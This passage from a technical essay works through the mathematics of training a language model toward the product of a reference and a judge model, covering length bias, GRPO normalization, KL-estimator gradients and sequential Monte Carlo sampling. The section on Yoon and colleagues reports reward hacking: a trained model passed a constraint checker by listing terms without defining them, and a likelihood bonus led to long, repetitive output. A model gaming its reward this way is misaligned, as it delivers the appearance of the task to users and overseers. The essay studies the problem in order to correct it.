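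The exact formula also has a factor for the interaction between the two contexts, which equals one when the contexts are conditionally independent given the token. Zheng and Li leave this factor out so that they can train the small network separately. They also give the small network's log-probability and the frequency correction a weight of 0.3, although the weight in their formula is one. They attribute this to differences of scale between the models. A smaller weight would also make sense if the two contexts carried overlapping evidence.

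On a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the combination raised the average speedup over ordinary decoding from 4.63 times with DFlash alone to 4.82 times. This gain reflects the small network and the correction together. A bad combination would only slow decoding here, because the large model rejects poor drafts, whereas a policy trained toward a bad product has no such check on its outputs.

### The shared prior of two language models

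Two language models may have learned from much of the same web text, so both may know which phrases and stock replies are common. This shared knowledge is part of m, and the product counts it twice. In the earlier example with a thousand good answers, the canned answer rose from 10% under each model to 92.5% under the target. If that 10% only reflects how common the answer is in the shared text, and m assigns the same probabilities as the two models, then pq/m equals p and the canned answer stays at 10%.

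Dividing by m would not remove everything the models share. The multiple-choice comparisons showed that models often make the same mistakes, which suggests that they rely on some of the same evidence, like doctors who have read the same test. If so, their agreement on an answer is weaker evidence than the product implies.

It is also unclear how to estimate m for whole outputs. Zheng and Li could estimate it by counting tokens, but most long outputs never appear in any corpus. A developer could use a third language model trained on general text, or the probability the judge assigns to the output without the prompt. These estimates could differ greatly, and pq/m is most sensitive to them where m is smallest.

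Suppose the three outputs have probabilities of almost exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under each of p, q and m. A fourth output is garbled text with probability 10⁻¹⁰ under both p and q, but 10⁻²⁰ under m. Its weight in pq/m is 10⁻²⁰/10⁻²⁰ = 1, the same as the total weight of the other three. The best policy would therefore produce garbled text half the time, although each model would produce it only about once in ten billion samples.

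This conclusion would be right if m were accurate, because both models would have raised the garbled text's probability by a factor of ten billion on independent evidence. More likely, the estimate of m is far too low. The reward log(q/m) also has no upper limit, so Z is no longer guaranteed to be at most one. If m is zero for an output that both models can write, the reward is infinite.

A developer can reduce this risk by subtracting only part of log m. Subtracting half of it lowers the garbled text's weight to 10⁻¹⁰. But the probabilities of the ordinary outputs are then proportional to p^1.5, which gives 0.703, 0.249 and 0.048, so some of the sharpening remains. A developer can also set a minimum value for m, which leaves outputs above the minimum fully corrected.

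### Rewards that change the target

Developers who don't want the plain product can change the reward and keep the KL penalty at β = 1. The table shows the best policy for four rewards on the four-output example, where p assigns probability 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and q assigns 0.1 to A and 0.6 to B. In the last row, m is 0.4 for B and 0.2 for each of the other outputs.

| Reward | Best policy is proportional to | A | B | If q = p |
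|---|---|---|---|---|
| log q | pq | 0.217 | 0.783 | p² |
| log(q/p) | q, on the reference's support | 0.143 | 0.857 | p |
| ½ log(q/p) | √(pq) | 0.345 | 0.655 | p |
| log(q/m) | pq/m | 0.357 | 0.643 | p²/m |

On-policy distillation, which trains the policy to copy the judge, uses the reward log(q/p). The objective is then −KL(π‖q), which no longer contains p, so D stays out only because the policy starts as a copy of the reference and never samples D.

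If the reward is half of log(q/p), the objective becomes −½KL(π‖p) − ½KL(π‖q), so the best policy is the geometric mean of p and q. Halving log q alone, which is the same as setting β = 2, instead gives a target proportional to p × √q, or p^1.5 when the models are identical. A target proportional to pᵃqᵇ sharpens identical models whenever a + b is greater than one.

Removing the sharpening is a drawback when the models have independent evidence. In the earlier example, both models give the right answer a probability of 60% but favor different wrong answers. The product gives the right answer 98%, the geometric mean gives it 83%, and a copy of the judge gives it 60%. If the models favor the same wrong answer, the product gives the right answer 70% and the geometric mean leaves it at 60%.

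The reward s log q − (1 − s) log p gives a target proportional to (pq)ˢ, which lets a developer choose a compromise between the product (s = 1) and the geometric mean (s = ½). For short answers, the developer can calculate the target for several values of s on questions with known answers, then choose the value that makes the correct answers most probable overall. A value near one would suggest that agreement between the models is strong evidence, while a value near one half would suggest that they mostly repeat each other.

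### Is lower entropy a fault?

Whether sharpening is harmful also depends on how the policy will be used. Korbak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a language model should mean approximating a target distribution chosen in advance. In an online discussion of their argument, researchers disagreed about how much of the original distribution the target should preserve.

One commenter thought that training should often end with a zero-entropy policy, because the model should choose whatever output looks best given its beliefs. He accepted that variety helps when a user samples several times, but argued for rewarding it directly in that case, for example by rewarding a solution that works when the previous attempts have failed. He thought staying close to web text was a poor way to get ten different answers. He valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and stops it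 from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up.

Another commenter thought it very important that the trained policy be a conditioned version of the original, meaning the original distribution restricted to outputs that satisfy some condition. If human feedback never becomes good enough to reward telling the truth, staying close to existing data gives some protection against a policy that exploits errors in the feedback. If a model is meant to predict the world, a conditioned prediction is what its users want. A further reply suggested that web text may already roughly match human preferences, in which case the reward model only needs to be accurate on similar text.

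Much of this disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. One participant contrasted finding the shortest path through a maze, where a single correct answer is better than a spread of good ones, with forecasting the weather, where the answer should express uncertainty. In the three-output example, sharpening raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 78% if the first output is right, and lowers it from 30% to 20% if the second is right. If the three outputs are possible kinds of weather and 0.6 is an accurate probability for the first, raising it to 0.78 makes the forecast worse.

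When the judge is a copy of the reference, the product target is the reference conditioned on a second sample from the same model matching the first. The chance of a match depends only on how common the output is. The target has lower entropy than the reference, but it concentrates on the most typical output, which may not be the best one. This sharpening also tends to favor shorter outputs.

A policy trained toward p², which needs no second model, is a useful baseline for testing a judge. If a policy trained toward pq does no better, the judge's own information has not improved the results.

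## Length, repetition and what likelihood rewards do in training

When the judge is a copy of the reference, the target squares every output's probability, which shrinks the probability of long outputs the most. Suppose both models stop with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise pick one of ten equally likely words. Their outputs average 99 words, but under the product target the average is about 0.11 words, and 90% of outputs are empty.

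### Why the product favors short outputs

Each particular word has probability 0.99/10 = 0.099, so an output of n words has probability 0.01 × 0.099ⁿ under either model. The square of this is 0.0001 × 0.0098ⁿ. There are 10ⁿ outputs of n words, so their products add up to 0.0001 × 0.098ⁿ, where 0.098 is 0.99²/10. Dividing by the sum over all lengths gives the target:

| Words in the output | Either model | Product target |
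|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 2 or more | 98.0% | 1.0% |

Stopping early is worthwhile because it raises the reward by more than it adds to the KL penalty. Each word lowers the reward by 2.3 nats, so 99 words lower it by about 229 nats. A policy that always stops immediately avoids this loss, and its KL penalty is only log 100 = 4.6 nats.

A judge that stops less often does not help if its stop probability is the same at every step. Every complete output contains exactly one stop token, so lowering the stop probability shrinks all the products by the same factor, which cancels when the target is normalized. Even if the judge stopped only once in a million steps, 90% of the target's outputs would be empty.

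The effect disappears when all outputs have the same length. If both models always wrote exactly 99 words, every output would be equally likely, and squaring would change nothing. The effect is weaker when the text is predictable. The next table shows this for models that still stop with probability 0.01 at each step.

| Choice of next word in both models | Target's chance of continuing at each step | Average words under the target |
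|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely words | 0.098 | 0.11 |
| Two words, 70% and 30% | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| Two words, 95% and 5% | 0.89 | 7.8 |
| Only one possible word | 0.98 | 49 |

Even in the last row the average length halves, because the models are still uncertain about when to stop.

Real models rarely stop in the middle of a sentence, which also helps prevent very short outputs. Suppose both models write 100-word answers, except that with a small probability they write nothing. If each word is a choice between two options with probabilities of 95% and 5%, the empty output gets most of the target's probability only when its probability under each model is above about 0.7%. If each word is one of ten equally likely words, this happens at any probability above 10⁻⁵⁰. The rarity of early stopping is therefore enough protection for predictable text but not for varied text.

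A developer can forbid the stop token for the first 50 words, but in the original example the target would then stop after exactly 50 words 90% of the time.

### Empty translations

Machine translation researchers found a similar problem years ago. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output and ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. A standard Transformer's most probable output was the empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. For a larger Transformer, the figure was 25.8%.

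Translation systems worked because they normally used beam search, which keeps only a few partial translations at each step and usually misses the most probable output. The standard model scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when it kept ten partial translations, but only 2.1 with exact search, which finds the most probable output. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) also shows quality peaking at ten partial translations and then falling as outputs become too short.

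These results concern the single most probable output. The policy would approach that output as β falls toward zero, but at β = 1 the product moves only part of the way toward it. An empty output can also be the most probable one and still be very rare, because each individual longer output is even less probable. The translation results are evidence that real models can rank short outputs too highly, but not of how often a product target would produce them.

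Stahlberg and Byrne also required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source. Many of the most probable translations were then only 30% to 50% as long as the source, so the bias toward short translations was not limited to empty ones.

### Averaging the reward over tokens

A common remedy is to divide log q(y) by the number of tokens in the output, |y|. With β = 1, the target is then proportional to

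p(y) × q(y)^(1/|y|).

The second factor, a geometric mean of token probabilities, does not shrink systematically as outputs get longer. In the example with ten equally likely words, outputs from this target average about 105 words, and only 0.1% are empty.

In translation, dividing by length corrected the length of the outputs but did not make exact search better than ordinary beam search. On the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the slower search, the division raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, while beam search without it scored 37.0.

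Averaging also rewards adding predictable text. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5 nats per token, or −150 in total. Repeating its last sentence adds 300 tokens at −0.05 nats each. This lowers the full log q(y) by 15 nats, to −165, but raises the average by 1.1 nats per token, to −0.41.

The reference can prevent this when β is large enough. If the reference gives the repeated tokens the same probabilities as the judge does, the repetitive answer is also 15 nats less likely under the reference. At β = 1, the 1.1-nat gain in reward is too small to offset that, and the repetitive answer is about a million times less likely than the original under the target. At β = 0.001, the reward counts a thousand times as much, so the target overwhelmingly favors the repetitive answer.

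Both effects are forms of *likelihood inflation*, in which the judge assigns higher probability to outputs that are no better in quality. A summed reward encourages short outputs, and an averaged reward encourages repetition. If the length is fixed, a summed reward can also favor repetition, since repeated text is usually more predictable than new text.

### Likelihood inflation in a training run

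The most direct evidence comes from Yoon, Seo and colleagues' *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). They trained models on requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The basic reward was the fraction of constraints the response satisfied.

This reward alone made the answers worse. One request was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list that used "!?!?" instead of bullet points. After training, the model listed the four terms without defining them and passed the check.

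Yoon and colleagues attribute the problem to omitting a factor from Bayes' rule. The probability of a response given the request and the constraints is proportional to its probability given the request alone, times the probability that it satisfies the constraints. The checking program covers only the second factor. For the first, they used a frozen copy of the starting model as a judge and showed it the request without the constraints.

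They first tried a direct bonus of 0.1 times the geometric mean of the judge's token probabilities, given only to responses that satisfied at least one constraint. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Quality | Prompts passed | Log-likelihood per token | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 22.2% | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 2.16 | 41.4% | −5.91 | 152 |
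| With the direct likelihood bonus | 1.91 | 36.8% | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| With a calibrated likelihood range | 4.01 | 28.8% | −1.42 | 550 |

With the direct bonus, likelihood per token rose well above its starting level while quality fell by half. The responses became long and repetitive, and the fraction of unique two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177. The responses might have grown even longer without the 2,048-token limit.

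A very small incentive produced this change. By the averages in the table, the bonus rose from about 0.02 to 0.05, while satisfying all the constraints earned a reward of 1. But the KL coefficient was only 0.001, so a gain of 0.03 in reward could offset almost 30 nats of divergence from the reference. At β = 1, the same gain would change the odds between two outputs by about 3%.

The calibrated version, called CALIF, pays for likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The judge's average log-likelihoods for these two responses set the lower and upper limits. A new response then earns a reward as follows:

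- Below the range, it earns only the constraint reward.
- Within the range, it earns an extra 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above the range, it earns nothing, even if it satisfies every constraint.

Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and responses grew to 780 tokens. Without the lower limit, quality fell to 2.16 and responses shrank to 106 tokens. Sampling several reference responses to make the range slightly wider or narrower had little effect.

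Across five model configurations with up to eight billion parameters, CALIF raised the share of prompts passed from 27.0% to 34.6%, while average quality barely changed (4.51 before and 4.59 after). The constraint reward alone, without the calibrated range, raised the pass rate to 44.9% but lowered quality to 2.96. Stronger KL regularization was a poor substitute. On Qwen3-1.7B, a coefficient of 0.05 kept quality at 3.98, but only 23.0% of prompts passed.

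Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood range with a quality score from a language model. In the two configurations they tested, training with scores from a 30-billion-parameter model produced higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95). The comparison somewhat favors the scoring model because training and evaluation used the same scoring prompt. The result still fits the earlier distinction between typical and good text, since a quality score can penalize repetition that likelihood rewards.

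None of these runs tests the product target. Their likelihood reward was bounded, averaged over tokens and combined with a constraint check, while the product target requires the full log q(y) as the only reward and a KL coefficient a thousand times larger. With the direct bonus, the average log-likelihood per token rose during training, but the summed log-likelihood fell from roughly −728 to −1,140 nats, estimated as average length times average score. A summed reward would therefore have discouraged the long responses.

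A summed reward would not have identified good responses either. In the run without the lower limit, the same multiplication gives about −724 nats, almost exactly the starting value, even though quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. A few unlikely tokens can have the same total log-probability as many likely ones.

### When β = 1 in the code is not a coefficient of one

Yoon and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives GRPO's standard objective. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ, but it does not divide the KL penalty by σ.

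Dividing the reward by σ is equivalent to multiplying β by σ. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) call this product an "effective regularisation constant" in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. With β set to one and an exact KL penalty, the target becomes roughly p(y) × q(y)^(1/σ). If σ is 20 nats, the judge's exponent is 0.05. When the judge scores one output 20 nats above another, its score then multiplies their relative probability by only e, about 2.7, instead of e²⁰, about 485 million.

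Long outputs tend to have a large σ. For the identical 200-token models from earlier, which choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, σ is about 5.5 nats. The product target raises the share of the more common token from 70% to 84%, but training with rewards divided by σ would raise it only to about 73%. When lengths also vary, σ can be far larger, and in the example with ten equally likely words it starts at about 230 nats.

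Short answers can have a σ below one, which increases the judge's influence instead. During training, σ shrinks as the policy concentrates on one output, which lowers the effective coefficient and makes the policy concentrate further. Each prompt also has its own σ, so no single β corrects for this.

A developer can avoid the problem by not dividing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, drops the division. Subtracting the average is nearly harmless, but Vojnovic and Yun's formula shows that when the average includes the output itself, the reward is multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. With eight outputs per prompt and a separate KL penalty, the judge's exponent would be 0.875. Comparing each output with the average of the others removes this factor.

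### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

The penalty itself can also be wrong. Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples, usually with the simple log-ratio from the start (K1) or a variant of it (K3):

K1 = log(π(y)/p(y)) and K3 = log(π(y)/p(y)) + p(y)/π(y) − 1.

Both estimates equal the KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less between samples. But *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating either one as part of the training loss gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each output and how often the policy produces that output, and differentiating the estimate accounts only for the first change.

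For K1, the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise but does not hold the policy near the reference. For K3, the gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(p‖π). With a reward of log q(y) and β = 1, the best policy is then

π(y) = p(y) / (λ − log q(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's weight now falls in proportion to its log-probability gap instead of exponentially, so this policy keeps outputs that the judge almost rules out.

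The table applies these results to the four-output example with q(C) = 10⁻⁹ instead of zero. It leaves out D, which the reference never generates. The two rows with divided rewards assume large groups of samples.

| What the code does with β = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, correct KL gradient | 0.217 | 0.783 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Full reward, K3 in the loss | 0.229 | 0.762 | 0.010 |
| Full reward, K1 in the loss | 0 | 1 | 0 |
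| Reward divided by σ, K3 in the loss (standard GRPO) | 0.455 | 0.513 | 0.031 |
| Reward divided by σ, correct KL gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the first row is the product target. With K3 in the loss, the policy writes C about ten million times as often as it should. Correcting the gradient without removing the division by σ can make the result worse. In the last row, the shrinking σ leads the policy to write only B. Vojnovic and Yun find the same collapse for questions with two answers when β is small enough.

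In outputs with many tokens, an early token affects which tokens come later and therefore the size of their penalties. Code often computes the penalty separately for each token, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that doing so misses this effect even when the samples come from the current policy. Their correction penalizes each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens.

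In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared these choices by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training was stable when they subtracted K1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient for whole outputs. Differentiating K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and using K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every coefficient.

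Differentiating K3 in the loss was stable even though its gradient is wrong, but it gave worse results than K1 in the reward. At a coefficient of 0.05, K1 in the reward did 6% better on average on mathematics and 19% better on science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% better for the Llama model. Lower coefficients gave higher scores, but these runs are weak evidence about β = 1 with a reward that varies by tens of nats. Their reward was one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. At β = 1, such a reward can multiply the odds of a right answer by at most e.

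Other estimates can also give the right gradient. Tang and Munos show that half the square of K1 does so for whole outputs, although it is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. In experiments on diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that training was stable only with this estimate. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) corrects K3 by multiplying it by a probability ratio that equals one but has a nonzero gradient.

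For the product target, the simplest reward is the net score from earlier, s(y) = log q(y) − log(π(y)/p(y)), summed over the whole output. Yao and colleagues warn against including the penalty in the reward when GRPO then divides by σ, because this changes GRPO's objective. That change matters less here, since the aim is the product target and not GRPO's usual objective. For a single prompt, dividing the whole net score by σ rescales the reward and penalty equally, so the best policy stays the same. It is still better to leave out the division, because σ approaches zero as the net scores become equal, and dividing by it then magnifies sampling noise near the target.

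The reference must also stay fixed, but some developers periodically replace it with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round reaches its optimum, k rounds are equivalent to one round with a coefficient of β/k. With β = 1, three rounds would give p(y)q(y)³.

Developers can check a training setup on a problem small enough to solve by hand. On the color example, a correct setup should end at the product target. A second test should use outputs of different lengths with several tokens each, because developers would not notice a missing stop token, an averaged reward or a penalty that ignores later tokens if they tested only one-token answers.

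## From whole outputs to next-token choices

A language model generates one token at a time, but the product target assigns probabilities to whole outputs. To sample from the target, a policy needs next-token probabilities that account for everything the two models might generate afterwards.

### The optimal next-token rule

Let h be a prefix, meaning the tokens written so far, and let p(h) and q(h) be the probabilities that each model's output begins with h. If c is a continuation that ends with the stop token, the complete output has probability p(h)p(c|h) under the reference and q(h)q(c|h) under the judge. Multiplying these and adding over all continuations gives the probability that the target's output begins with h:

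π*(h) = p(h) × q(h) × V(h) / Z, where V(h) = Σ p(c|h)q(c|h).

V(h), the *continuation overlap*, is the probability that both models would write the same continuation if they continued independently from h. V equals Z before the first token and 1 once the output is complete.

The target's probability for the next token s is π*(hs) divided by π*(h), which gives

π*(s|h) = p(s|h) × q(s|h) × V(hs) / V(h).

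The *token-level product* leaves out V(hs). It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each next token and divides by N(h), the sum of these products over all tokens, which is the probability that both models choose the same next token. The two rules agree when V(hs) is the same for every possible next token, as *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) notes for a single model. Real text rarely meets this condition, but the earlier examples with identical 200-token models do, because the probabilities at each position don't depend on earlier tokens.

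### Agreeing now and disagreeing later

Suppose both models give A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4 as the first token. The second token is x or y. After A, the reference gives x and y probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while the judge gives them 0.01 and 0.99. After B, both models give x probability 0.99 and y probability 0.01.

| Output | Reference p | Judge q | Token-level product | Sequence-level product |
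|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.594 | 0.006 | 34.6% | 2.2% |
| Ay | 0.006 | 0.594 | 34.6% | 2.2% |
| Bx | 0.396 | 0.396 | 30.8% | 95.6% |
| By | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

The token-level product gives A a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. But V is 0.0198 after A and 0.9802 after B. Multiplying by V changes the weights to 0.36 × 0.0198 = 0.0071 for A and 0.16 × 0.9802 = 0.1568 for B, so the sequence-level product gives A a probability of only 4%.

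The difference comes from when the normalization happens, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains for a single model. The sequence-level product normalizes once, over complete outputs. The token-level product normalizes at every token, so each output's probability is p(y)q(y) divided by the product of N(h) over its prefixes h. Where the models disagree, N(h) is small, and dividing by it offsets the penalty for disagreement. After A, N(h) is 0.0198, so the division makes both A outputs about 50 times more likely.

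The omission can also reverse the effect on length. In the earlier example with ten equally likely words, independent samples from the two models both stop at a given step with probability 0.0001 and choose the same word with probability 0.098. The token-level product therefore stops at about one step in a thousand. Its outputs average 980 words, compared with 99 for the models themselves and 0.11 for the sequence-level product. V is 1 after the stop token but only 0.00011 after any word, because the rest of the two samples would still have to match.

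When the two models are identical, the token-level product is ordinary sampling at a temperature of one half, which squares the next-token probabilities and rescales them. V(h) is then exp(−H₂), where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of the continuations. Tomihari and Sato prove that this entropy accounts for the entire difference between the token-level and sequence-level products. If two tokens are equally likely, but one leads to continuations with an H₂ of 2 nats and the other to continuations with 5, the token-level product gives them equal probability, while the sequence-level product favors the first by e³, or about 20 to 1. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes this as a preference for tokens with few but likely continuations. Such a token could begin either a careful proof or a stock reply.

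### A test with two prompts

Chan and colleagues compared the two products on a small problem where the desired result is clear. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and treated GPT-2 with each prompt as a separate model. Multiplying the two distributions should favor physicists who also wrote books.

A search guided by the token-level product produced 200 completions ending in a period. Each completion received two scores, its probability under the token-level product and the product of its two whole-string probabilities, rescaled over the 200 completions. The token-level product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Words like "a" and "my" are likely first words after both prompts, so the token-level product gives them high probability even if the completions they lead to are unlikely.

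Chan and colleagues then compared both sets of scores with GPT-2's probabilities for the same completions after a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". These probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the sequence-level scores and a statistically insignificant 0.090 with the token-level scores.

The test uses one old model and one pair of prompts, and the search may have missed completions that the sequence-level product favors. Part of the high correlation could also come from general fluency, since a short, common phrase is likely after any of the three prompts. Correlating each single prompt's scores with the joint prompt's would show how much multiplying them adds. Still, the near-zero correlation of the token-level scores is hard to dismiss, because they came from the same model and two prompts.

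### Sampling from the product with sequential Monte Carlo

Computing V exactly would require a sum over all continuations. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Chan and colleagues use, avoids this by writing several outputs side by side and correcting for the missing V as it goes. The partial outputs are called particles, and all start out empty with equal weights. For the plain product, the method repeats three steps:

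1. **Extend.** Each unfinished particle draws its next token from the token-level product.
2. **Weight.** The program multiplies each particle's weight by N(h), which undoes the normalization in the first step. Particles lose weight wherever the models disagree.
3. **Resample.** If a few particles hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set from the old one in proportion to weight. Heavy particles get copied, light ones tend to disappear, and the weights become equal again.

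When every particle has stopped, the program picks one with probability proportional to its weight. As the number of particles grows, the distribution of the chosen particle approaches the sequence-level product.

In the example with A and B, ten particles would typically split into seven that start with A and three with B. After the first token, each particle has a weight of 0.52, because the first-token normalization is the same for all of them. After the second token, each A particle has a weight of 0.52 × 0.0198 = 0.010, and each B particle has 0.52 × 0.9802 = 0.51. The seven A particles then account for 4.5% of the total weight, close to the correct 4.3%.

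The method can fail when good prefixes are rare. There is a 2.5% chance that all ten particles start with A, and reweighting can't then produce a B. The weights also reflect a disagreement between the models only after the particles reach it. If the models agreed for 50 tokens after A and then diverged, resampling before that point could eliminate every particle that starts with B.

### Results on five tasks

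Chan and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 (14B). The tasks were sorting words, writing SQL database queries, producing JSON that fits a schema, solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU). They used ten particles and 100 examples per dataset. In the main experiments, they combined each model with itself under two different prompts. Accuracy is the share of the particles' weight on correct outputs.

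Chan and colleagues give each of the two distributions an exponent of one half, so their target is the rescaled geometric mean √(pq). Their results are therefore evidence about combining models by multiplying their distributions, but not about the sharper product target, whose exponents are both one.

The table gives the accuracy of the better prompt alone, followed by that of the combination, in percent.

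| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| SQL | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| JSON | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| GSM8K | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| MMLU | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

The combination beat the better prompt in eight of the fifteen cases, all with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. These intervals cover variation between five runs, so they may understate how much the results would change with other questions. The largest gain, for Phi on GSM8K, started from a suspiciously low baseline. A model of that size should solve most grade-school problems, so the combination may mainly have fixed a problem with the prompts or the answer format.

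On MMLU, the combination did worse than the better prompt for all three models. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining helps most when both prompts do moderately well on the same question, and that there is little to gain when one succeeds and the other fails. A large gap between the prompts' scores can also hurt, since both prompts have equal weight. The combination scored between the two prompts for Llama on MMLU, where they scored 45.5% and 58.3%, and for Qwen on GSM8K, where they scored 66.8% and 84.8%.

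A mixture of the two distributions has an expected accuracy exactly equal to the average of the two prompts' accuracies. The geometric mean beat that average in fourteen of the fifteen cases and nearly equaled it in the other. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each output, which requires agreement even more strictly, did slightly better overall. Chan and colleagues report similar gains from combining two different models under the same prompt, the setup closest to a separate reference and judge.

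They also examined whether sampling closer to the target improves accuracy. They measured closeness by the average logarithm of the method's estimate of Z, which is higher when the samples follow the target more closely. For the geometric mean and the minimum, closeness and accuracy mostly had significant positive correlations. For Phi on word sorting, combining token by token gave 26.2% accuracy, which did not beat using the better prompt alone, while sequential Monte Carlo gave 28.5%.

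Most of the improvement came from the first few particles, and accuracy changed little beyond ten. Turning off resampling also made little difference in tests with the minimum, so the weights seem to account for most of the gain at this scale. But ten particles took nearly five seconds per example on the JSON task, compared with about 0.3 seconds for one model. Combining models with different tokenizers took 76 to 155 seconds, because the program had to work byte by byte.

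### When closer sampling does not help

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* for the case where the two models are identical, so the sequence-level target is a power of the reference. They mostly used p⁴, which corresponds to β = 1/3, while β = 1 would give p².

Talwar and colleagues found that sequential Monte Carlo did not get close to this target with a realistic amount of computation. When they used 64 particles, the effective number fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final outputs came from only six distinct prefixes. A simpler method, which repeatedly kept and copied the most likely partial outputs, achieved most of the same accuracy gains. They conclude that the samplers had worked by finding likely outputs, not by following the target distribution.

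To test the target itself, they trained a policy toward it using KL-regularized reinforcement learning with a log-likelihood reward. The policy started as the reference at a low temperature, so it already matched the token-level rule, and training only had to add the effect of V. The trained policy came much closer to the target than the samplers did. But on mathematics and science questions, it was more accurate than low-temperature sampling only when the reference was already fairly well suited to the task.

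Chan and colleagues' positive correlation and this negative result are compatible. Two prompts can lead to different errors, so an output that is likely under both is more likely to be correct. Raising one model's probabilities to a power adds no information, and following the resulting target more closely helps only if the model's likely outputs are already good. In Talwar and colleagues' tests, the higher exponent and longer answers also make the weights more uneven, which makes sampling harder.

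### What reinforcement learning has to learn

A trained policy has no particles or weights to correct its choices and no formula for V, so training has to build the effect of V into its next-token probabilities.

The derivation of the product target works from any prefix as well as from an empty page. Starting at h, the average net score of the rest of the output, which is the remaining reward minus the remaining KL penalty, equals

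log V(h) − KL(π(·|h)‖π*(·|h)).

log V(h) is the highest average score the policy can achieve from prefix h onward. While the policy still produces poor continuations of h, estimates of V(h) based on its samples are too low.

In the A and B example, the policy starts as a copy of the reference. The reward for the first token alone is −0.51 nats for A and −0.92 for B, which favors A. But the total reward averages −5.07 nats for sampled outputs that start with A and −0.97 for those that start with B, so training on complete outputs makes B more likely.

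This depends on giving the first token credit for what follows. If the code credits each token only with its own reward and penalty, the best next-token distribution at every step is proportional to p(s|h)q(s|h), and training leads to the token-level product. In this example, training would then raise the probability of A from 60% to 69% when it should lower it to 4%.

Some algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the future score from each prefix. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a critic plays a role similar to V. With or without a critic, the policy learns from its own samples, so it learns little about prefixes it never generates.

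### When agreement is rare

Suppose the outputs that both models agree on have a total probability of one in a million under the reference. A batch of 1,024 samples from the starting policy then has about a 0.1% chance of containing one of them. As *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* explains, reinforcement learning directly changes an output's probability only if that output is sampled. Otherwise, its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other outputs.

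The policy may therefore get stuck far from the target with no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to one of these rare outputs, which has reference probability 10⁻⁶, and 10⁻⁹ to every other output the reference writes. The target then produces the rare output 99.8% of the time. The starting policy's J is about −20.7 nats, and the best possible is −14.5. But nearly every batch contains only outputs with identical scores, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

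Some outputs with equally low probability are easier to find. A sequence of twenty tokens, each with a reference probability of one half, also has a probability of about one in a million. But if the judge scores the right token higher at each step, the policy can learn the tokens separately, because half of its first samples contain the right first token and those samples score higher on average. Finding the output is much harder when it depends on one rare early choice, such as an opening token that the reference produces once in a million outputs.

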